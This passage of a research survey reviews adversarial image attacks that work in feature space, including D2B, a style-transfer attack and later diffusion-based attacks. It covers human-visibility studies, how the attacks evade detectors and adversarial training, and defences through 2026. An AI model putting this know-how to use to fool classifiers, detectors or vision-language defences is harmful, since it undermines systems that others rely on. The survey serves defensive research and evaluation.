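Only one of the fractions can be above zero, and it gives the share of the allowance that the neuron has used. Because the exponent is very high, the penalty is negligible until the activation is almost at its limit. The penalty is about 0.00007 at 90% of the allowance, about 13,400 at 99%, and 100,000 at the limit. For the neuron at 0 in the earlier example, the penalty rises from 0.00007 to 13,400 as the activation goes from 0.228 to 0.251.

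Standard barrier methods use a logarithm, which goes to infinity at the limit. This causes numerical errors here, because one step can activate an inactive neuron and push it past its limit. A penalty that starts only beyond the limit does nothing to restrain activations as they approach it. Xu and colleagues also tried a linear penalty that starts at 95% of the allowance, but it was slower and constrained the activations less well. Because a small change in pixels can cause a large jump in quantiles, they choose the step size by binary search, reducing it whenever a trial run breaks the limits.

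They compared the penalty with clipping and with the two-step method of Kumari and colleagues (2019), which first finds damaging activations and then searches for an image that produces them. They tested all three on the adversarially trained ResNet-152 with the same tight, fixed limit. The penalty kept 97% of images within the limits, and neither alternative kept any. Clipping fails because the attacker clips values in a modified copy of the network, but the unmodified network doesn't clip them. The two-step method tends to pick combinations of activations that no image can produce.

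On average, the most extreme activation used 91% of its allowance under the penalty, 204% under the two-step method and 429% under clipping. The alternatives' figures are about two to five times the penalty's, not the order of magnitude that Xu and colleagues describe. The success rates were close, at 25.8% for the penalty and 21.9% for both alternatives, so the penalty's main benefit is control over the activations.

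With VGG-16 as the reference model, some images showed a checkerboard pattern, probably because D2B limits each neuron without regard to its neighbours. A smoothing term, described in an appendix, penalises activations that change much more or less than those around them. With the quantile bound alone, viewers took images from D2B10, the mildest attack, for real only 13% of the time. Adding the smoothing term raised the rate to 50%, but for D2B50 the rate rose only from 14% to 20%.

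### Success and visibility on ImageNet

The main experiments compared D2B with seven attacks on ImageNet. Three were BIM, the style attack and the semantic attack. The other four were a spatial attack that shifts pixels, a sparse attack that avoids large changes to conspicuous pixels, a "hot-cold" attack that limits the loss of structural similarity, and a latent attack that uses the two-step method. Targeted attacks were run on an ordinary ResNet-50, and untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-152 from Xie and colleagues. Xie and colleagues trained their networks only on perturbed images. Training a ResNet-152 without denoising blocks took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors. An untargeted attack counted as successful only if the true label was missing from the network's top five predictions.

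For each attack setting, viewers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw 100 pairs of images. Each pair contained a real photograph and its altered version, which appeared one after the other for 2.5 seconds each. Viewers then picked the image that looked fake. Three people judged each pair, and the comparison covered 37 settings and involved 252 people.

These are the results for the adversarially trained ResNet-152. A range means the paper gives different figures for the same setting. The last two columns give distances, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

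| Setting | Success rate | Human preference | $\ell_2$ distance | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM4 | 58% | 30% | 14.49 | 0.04 |
| D2B10 | 61–67% | 42–50% | 6.65 | 0.11 |
| D2B40 | 97% | 36–41% | 21.84 | 0.22 |
| D2B50 | 98–100% | 20% | 27.08 | 0.26 |

BIM with half the bound (BIM2) is about as hard to notice as D2B40 but succeeds only 37% of the time. The semantic attack can match D2B40's success, but viewers then take its images for real only 4% of the time. D2B40 offers by far the best trade-off against this network. It is not invisible, since viewers picked out the fake in roughly six pairs out of ten. The stronger D2B50 gains about a point of success but loses about half of the preference rate.

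Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has little effect on D2B. The likely reason is that D2B's changes are much larger than those the network had trained to resist. It had trained on changes of up to 16 levels. BIM2 and BIM4 stay well inside that bound, at about 5 and 10 levels, while D2B40's largest change averages 0.22 of the range, or 56 levels. BIM could not simply use a larger bound, because viewers in the ResNet-50 study took BIM images for real only 9% of the time at about 20 levels. D2B can make much larger changes before people notice because it concentrates them on existing detail. When Xu and colleagues reduced the allowance almost to zero and magnified the result, BIM's changes covered the picture fairly evenly, while D2B's followed the shapes in it.

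Against the ordinary ResNet-50, D2B is of little use to an attacker who only wants the network to output a chosen wrong label. BIM with a bound of 1% of the range succeeded every time, and viewers could not tell its images from real ones (50%). D2B20 also succeeded every time and scored 49% on the same test. D2B has an advantage only if the attacker also wants the network to be very confident, which Xu and colleagues measure by how far the target label's score exceeds the next highest. D2B40 reached a margin of 80, close to BIM4's 82, and viewers preferred its images 39% or 43% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 27% for BIM4.

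This result does not hold for every network. Xu and colleagues' strongest listed setting, D2B50, matched or exceeded BIM4's confidence on ResNet-50, MobileNet and DenseNet. On VGG-19, D2B50 reached only 40, compared with 57 for BIM4, and D2B10 averaged −2, so the target label usually didn't come first.

### The style attack in the same study

The style attack did badly in this study. In targeted attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50, a milder version succeeded 69% of the time with a human preference rate of 37%, and a stronger version succeeded 97% of the time with a preference rate of 12%. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-152, the milder version succeeded on 66% of images with a preference rate of 35%. These preference rates are all lower than the 41.9% average that Xu and colleagues reported in the AAAI paper.

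It is not a clean replication. The original attack took its style features from a deep layer of VGG-19, while these two versions used shallower layers of VGG-16, and encoder depth affects what the attack alters. The original visibility ratings also came from an untargeted setting, whereas the ResNet-50 attacks here were targeted and so probably needed larger changes. In the first study, more people judged each pair, and they had less time and were asked to pick the realistic image instead of the fake. The effect of each difference is unknown, but the 12% figure shows that a style attack can be easy to spot when its settings are strong enough to succeed almost every time.

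### Detection and transfer

Xu and colleagues then tested the attacks against three detection methods. Feature squeezing compares the network's outputs for an image and a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colours. The second method compresses the image as a JPEG, which may destroy the perturbation. The third is a detector by Hu and colleagues (2019). The test used 100 D2B40 images made for the adversarially trained ResNet-152. Of these, 79, 97 and 99 got past three settings of feature squeezing, and 64 got past JPEG compression. The corresponding counts for BIM4 were 50, 55, 57 and 57.

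These counts make D2B look better than it should, because they appear to include images that had never fooled the network. The latent attack, which succeeded 1% of the time on ResNet-50, has counts of 0 or 1 there. BIM4's success rate was 58% before compression, so it lost almost nothing, while D2B40's was 97% and fell by about a third. Hu and colleagues' detector missed 46 of 70 D2B40 images and 48 of 70 BIM4 images.

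The ordinary ResNet-50 allows a fairer comparison, since BIM4 and D2B both fool it nearly every time. D2B100, which is allowed to change activations as much as BIM4 does, got past feature squeezing 37, 88 and 100 times out of 100, against 30, 91 and 100 for BIM4. After compression, the counts were 57 for D2B100 and 51 for BIM4. Only Hu and colleagues' detector showed a clear difference between them, missing 60 of 70 D2B100 images and 46 of 70 BIM4 images. Xu and colleagues report a human preference rate of 50% for D2B100. This is hard to reconcile with the 43% they report for D2B50, which is allowed half as much change.

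Xu and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, which take the detectors into account. They suggest that an attacker could use D2B's low visibility to make larger changes that evade detection, but they did not build such an attack. The detectors were not designed for D2B either, and Xu and colleagues left defences specific to it for future work.

D2B images transfer to other networks about as well as pixel-bounded ones. Of 100 untargeted D2B40 images made for the adversarially trained ResNet-152, between 47 and 60 also fooled each of four other networks. The range for PGD with a 4% bound was 46 to 61. Viewers found the D2B40 images more realistic, at 41% against 30%. The style attack transferred less well than PGD to all four networks. Its inventors had reported the opposite on their AAAI poster, though again with different settings and a different source network.

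Targeted attacks rarely transferred to other architectures. Of 100 D2B100 images made for one ResNet-50, 44 produced the chosen label on a second ResNet-50 with different weights, but none did on VGG-19, DenseNet or MobileNet. The other attacks succeeded with at most two images in 100 on those three networks. Xu and colleagues point out that targeted transfer usually requires special techniques, such as attacking several networks at once, and they did not use any.

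## Defences and later use by other researchers, 2020 to 2026

### Training on style-attacked images

In an appendix to the AAAI paper, Xu and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defence against their own attack. They trained one ResNet-18 on style-attacked CIFAR-10 images and, for comparison, one each on clean images, PGD images and images from the texture version of Bhattad and colleagues' semantic attack. They ran four untargeted attacks on each network, using 1,000 test images. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rates, in per cent.

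| Training images | Clean accuracy | Style attack | HSV colour shift | Semantic attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1 | 100 | 62.2 | 100 | 99.6 |
| PGD | 78.1 | 94.0 | 65.1 | 78.8 | 44.2 |
| Semantic attack | 76.9 | 95.7 | 69.9 | 66.2 | 62.5 |
| Style attack | 82.4 | 73.3 | 48.3 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

Each network resisted its own training attack best, or nearly best, and resisted most others poorly. PGD training had little effect on the style attack, nor did style training have much effect on PGD. But semantic training cut PGD's success by more than a third, and style training helped a little against the HSV shift. According to the appendix text, PGD training had some effect on the HSV shift and none on the semantic attack, but the table and the main text report the reverse.

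An attack success rate of 73.3% still means poor protection, and the comparison with PGD training is uneven. Because the style attack is slow, Xu and colleagues trained on it for only 25 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the other attacks. The test was also easier for the PGD-trained network, which was trained on changes of 8/255 but tested on changes of only 4/255.

Increasing the number of optimisation steps per training image from 50 to 200 cut the attack's success rate from 83.2% to 73.7%, but using 400 steps made little further difference. A deeper network lowered the rate to 66.4% with 200 steps, while a wider one lowered it only to 72.5%. Xu and colleagues leave open whether they had not found the right settings or whether training in feature space is inherently harder. They reported no comparable training against the content attack.

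### What a certificate covers

The style attack's success against Pixel-DP, a certified defence, does not refute the certificate. Against two other CIFAR-10 models, the attack moved images by an average $\ell_2$ distance of 4 to 5. A guarantee with a radius of 0.5, for example, would still be true, because it does not cover images moved that far.

A certificate against the style attack would instead have to guarantee that the classifier $M$ gives the same answer after every permitted change of style:

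$$M\left(f^{-1}(a(f(x)))\right)=M(x)\quad\text{for every }a\in\mathbb{A}$$

On ImageNet, the proof would have to cover every permitted setting of 1,024 factors, which is far fewer than the number of pixel values. But it would also have to account for the decoder as well as the classifier, and it would hold only for that decoder. An attacker who trained a different decoder would produce different images from the same factors, and these could again fall outside the guarantee.

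### Perturbing statistics inside the network

In *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020), Shu, Wu and colleagues train against style changes without using a decoder. They split a trained network in two, multiply the channel means and standard deviations at the split by the most damaging factors they can find, and pass the result straight to the second half. They then retrain the second half on both the altered and the unaltered activations. The method, Adversarial Batch Normalization (AdvBN), appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

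AdvBN's formula is almost the same as the style attack's, but the settings differ. AdvBN uses one set of factors for a whole batch of images. On a ResNet-50, each factor can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 2.1, so it can erase a channel's contrast or slightly invert it. The style attack uses separate factors for each image and, in its untargeted form, keeps them between two-thirds and 1.5.

Shu and colleagues designed AdvBN to help networks cope with natural changes of appearance, and they did not test it on the Purdue attack. It modestly improved accuracy, from 24.1% to 27.9% on black-and-white sketches and from 7.4% to 11.9% on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs.

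Their closest test to the Purdue attack is less encouraging. They applied AdvBN to the activations of a VGG-19 encoder, chose the factors that most misled VGG-19, and decoded the results into images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 1.6% of these images correctly, and the AdvBN-trained one 4.7%. When the activations were decoded without changing the style, both models scored about 46%, so the altered statistics caused most of the loss in accuracy. The factors were much more extreme than the style attack allows, and AdvBN might do better against milder ones. But 4.7% is poor even for such strong changes, because the images were chosen to mislead VGG-19 rather than ResNet-50.

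*Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also works on means and standard deviations. It reports that adversarial images shift these statistics, and its defence recalibrates them with some added randomness. This greatly improved robustness to Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack, according to the paper, but the improvement may not carry over to the style attack, which shifts the statistics deliberately rather than as a side effect of changing pixels.

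### Making the style attack transfer

The most detailed independent use of the style attack is in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* by Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), who wanted images that fool a network the attacker cannot see. They used the original attack to make images meant to fool three networks at once, allowing factors of up to 3. It succeeded on 54.2% of the images, but only 12.4% also fooled a fourth, unseen network. The AAAI poster had reported much higher transfer rates, though with other networks and settings.

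Liu and colleagues then added two techniques from pixel attacks. They used momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, and they randomly resized and padded the image during the attack to make the result less specific to one network. They also raised the limit on attack strength in stages, up to a factor of 3.5, instead of choosing the strength in advance. The attack stops once a separate group of "validation" networks assigns the true label a low enough probability. With these changes, 95.5% of images fooled the networks used to make them and 58.3% fooled the unseen one. The second figure is somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues tuned the stopping threshold on that same network.

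They also sent the images to ten other classifiers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of them. The pixel attack uses the same staged method with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of up to 20 levels.

| Classifier | Clean | Original style attack | Pixel attack | Modified style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 67.6 | 61.2 | 65.1 | 37.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained with feature denoising | 80.3 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 47.8 |
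| DeepAugment + AugMix (varied training images) | 96.1 | 89.3 | 58.9 | 63.2 |
| Swin-L | 99.1 | 90.7 | 66.6 | 61.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 81.3 | 86.0 |

Adversarial training protected the first two models almost completely from the pixel attack. They lost less than three points, while the other three models lost between 18 and 37. It gave no such protection against the modified style attack, under which the first two models lost 30 and 33 points, about as many as DeepAugment and Swin-L. EfficientNet-L2 lost only 14 points without any adversarial training. Because the attacker had no access to any of these models, these results are better evidence than the original AAAI results that adversarial training on pixel attacks does little to protect against style attacks.

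It is less clear that the images still look natural. The average factor among successful images corresponds to about 1.9, and viewers in the AAAI study could pick out the attacked image more often than not at 1.5. Liu and colleagues print examples, but the human judges in their work scored their pixel-bounded method, not the style version. The judging was part of a 2021 contest for "unrestricted" attacks on ImageNet, which Liu and colleagues won with the pixel-bounded method against 1,558 other teams.

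*Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (Zhou, Pei and Zhan, 2022), a rougher preprint, found a similar pattern with its own style-transfer attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD did slightly better than this attack against an ordinary ResNet-18 (99% to 96%) but much worse against a PGD-trained network (54% to 78%).

### Diffusion models as the decoder

From 2023, researchers increasingly used diffusion models, which learn to produce realistic images by removing noise step by step, to build attacks without a pixel bound. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, trace this line to an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker encodes a photograph into a compact code, adds noise, then perturbs the noisy code. The diffusion model removes the noise, and a decoder turns the result into an image. An optimiser adjusts the perturbation until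 a classifier misclassifies the image.

The arrangement resembles the style attack, with an encoder, a perturbation in the middle and a decoder, but the attacker can use an existing diffusion model instead of training a decoder on the target's data. The perturbation can also alter any part of the encoder's output, while the style attack changes only two numbers per channel.

Memory is the main constraint on diffusion attacks. To compute gradients, the attacker normally has to store every denoising step, so most attacks add only a little noise before perturbing the image and use few steps. IDATA recomputes the intermediate states when it needs them, which keeps memory use constant. It also perturbs broad structure rather than fine detail, because broad changes transfer better between networks. Pan and colleagues report that IDATA succeeds more often than earlier attacks and changes images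 less visibly. They compare its memory use with that of three other diffusion attacks, which indicates that new methods now have to compete on memory.

Even with better generators, fooling the model conflicts with keeping the image realistic. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats these goals as competing preferences and optimises them in separate stages. In *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate over the denoising steps and can make the result look unlike a real photograph.

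No one appears to have published a re-test of either Purdue attack in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how the two would compare with current diffusion attacks or perform against current defences.

### Defending against attacks nobody has seen yet

If training against one attack protects only against that attack, a defender still has to prepare for new kinds. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured this on twelve attacks in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. Eight came from ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of unforeseen attacks that includes artificial snow, wood grain and kaleidoscope patterns. The others were $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, ReColor, which shifts colours, and StAdv, which moves pixels around. Neither Purdue attack is among the twelve, although ReColor is fairly close to a style change.

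A CIFAR-10 network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks classified 51% of images correctly under that attack, 56% under ReColor and 6% under StAdv. It classified only 1.3% of images correctly under every one of the twelve attacks. As in the Purdue results, some resistance carries over to other attacks, but researchers can't assume it will.

Dai and colleagues then looked for a way to make more of it carry over. They proved that, with high probability, the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most

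$$M_1\,(R_1+R_2)+D$$

Here $R_1$ is the largest $\ell_2$ distance the first attack can move the network's class scores, averaged over a sample of images. $R_2$ is the same quantity for the second attack. $M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows. The bound applies whatever kind of change each attack makes, so one of them could be the style attack. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model will do about equally well against both.

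A defender can shrink only the term for the attack they know, so Dai and colleagues penalise how far that attack moves the network's scores. They found by experiment that other attacks often move the scores less too. For a network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 2% to 48% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. The benefit was much smaller over all twelve attacks. The best variant, which used random noise in place of an attack, raised the share of images classified correctly under every attack to only 8.4%.

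Their other remedy is to retrain the network briefly whenever a new attack appears. Simple retraining makes the network less robust to earlier attacks. After ten passes on StAdv images, accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks fell from 70% to 45%, but only to 62% with the penalty. After a sequence of four attacks, their best-performing version correctly classified 35% of images under all four. Training on all four from the start reached 37% but took more than twice as long. Brief retraining could presumably include the style attack, but it would take a lot of computation because Xu and colleagues used 400 steps per image.

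### Faces and vision-language models

Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) addressed this computational burden for face recognition in *StyleAT*. They knew of no established defence against attacks that make general edits to a face, such as its age, pose or expression. Their attack, BoundStyle, perturbs the internal code of StyleGAN3, a generator of realistic faces, and limits the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation. "Style" here means that code, which controls much more than colour and texture. BoundStyle is about 9.5 times faster than DiffPrivate, a leading diffusion attack. For training, they weaken it further by running only a few steps.

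Their defence, StyleAT, trains on clean faces, faces edited by BoundStyle, and edited faces with a small PGD perturbation added. It raised accuracy under BoundStyle by up to 28.6%, while defences not designed for such edits raised it by at most 6.0%. StyleAT also raised accuracy by up to 46.3% under DiffPrivate, which it had not trained on.

Shapira and colleagues take the larger gain as evidence that the defence generalises to unknown edits, but much of that gain may be due to the PGD images. They found that DiffPrivate adds faint pixel perturbations as well as visible edits, and that JPEG compression, which mainly removes faint perturbations, weakens DiffPrivate considerably. BoundStyle shows no clear sign of such perturbations.

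The same difference affects purification, a defence that adds noise to an incoming image and then uses a diffusion model to remove that noise, ideally along with any adversarial perturbation. Purification worked against DiffPrivate but worsened the results against BoundStyle. It may have little to remove when an attack makes a plausible change to the picture. The Purdue style attack would probably pose the same problem, though this is untested.

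According to *PureProof*, presented at CVPR in 2026, purification is a widely adopted defence for vision-language models, which take images and text together. The paper reports that purification blocks current targeted attacks but that researchers have seldom tested attacks with defences in place, and it proposes an attack meant to survive purification. Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, use a diffusion model to gradually add natural features that carry the target's meaning to an image, so that the result stays close to ordinary photographs. Both attacks exploit the weakness that concerned Xu and colleagues, which is that a defence may not remove or resist changes that still leave a picture looking normal to a person.

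### Is there a real bound?

Critics can object that without an agreed limit, "imperceptible" means only that some viewers in a small study failed to spot the change. The Purdue studies are open to this objection, because only a handful of people judged each pair of images and the style attack scored quite differently in the two studies. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) makes a related criticism of attacks constrained by meaning, arguing that the boundary is hard to define and the results are therefore hard to evaluate.

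Xu and colleagues can reply that both attacks have explicit limits in feature space. Other researchers can reproduce these limits and defenders can train against them, which is impossible with an attack whose only limit is that the picture must look acceptable.

The reply answers the criticism that the attacks are unbounded, but it does not show that people will fail to notice the changes. Liu and colleagues kept the style attack's formula but raised the factor to 3.5, and the formula gives no basis for calling that too much. The limits are also hard to compare across papers. A bound of 8/255 permits the same pixel changes whichever network is attacked, but the effect of a factor of 1.5 depends on the encoder and layer, and the content attack's allowance depends on the reference model. Anyone who changes the encoder, layer or strength therefore needs a new study of whether viewers notice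 the changes.
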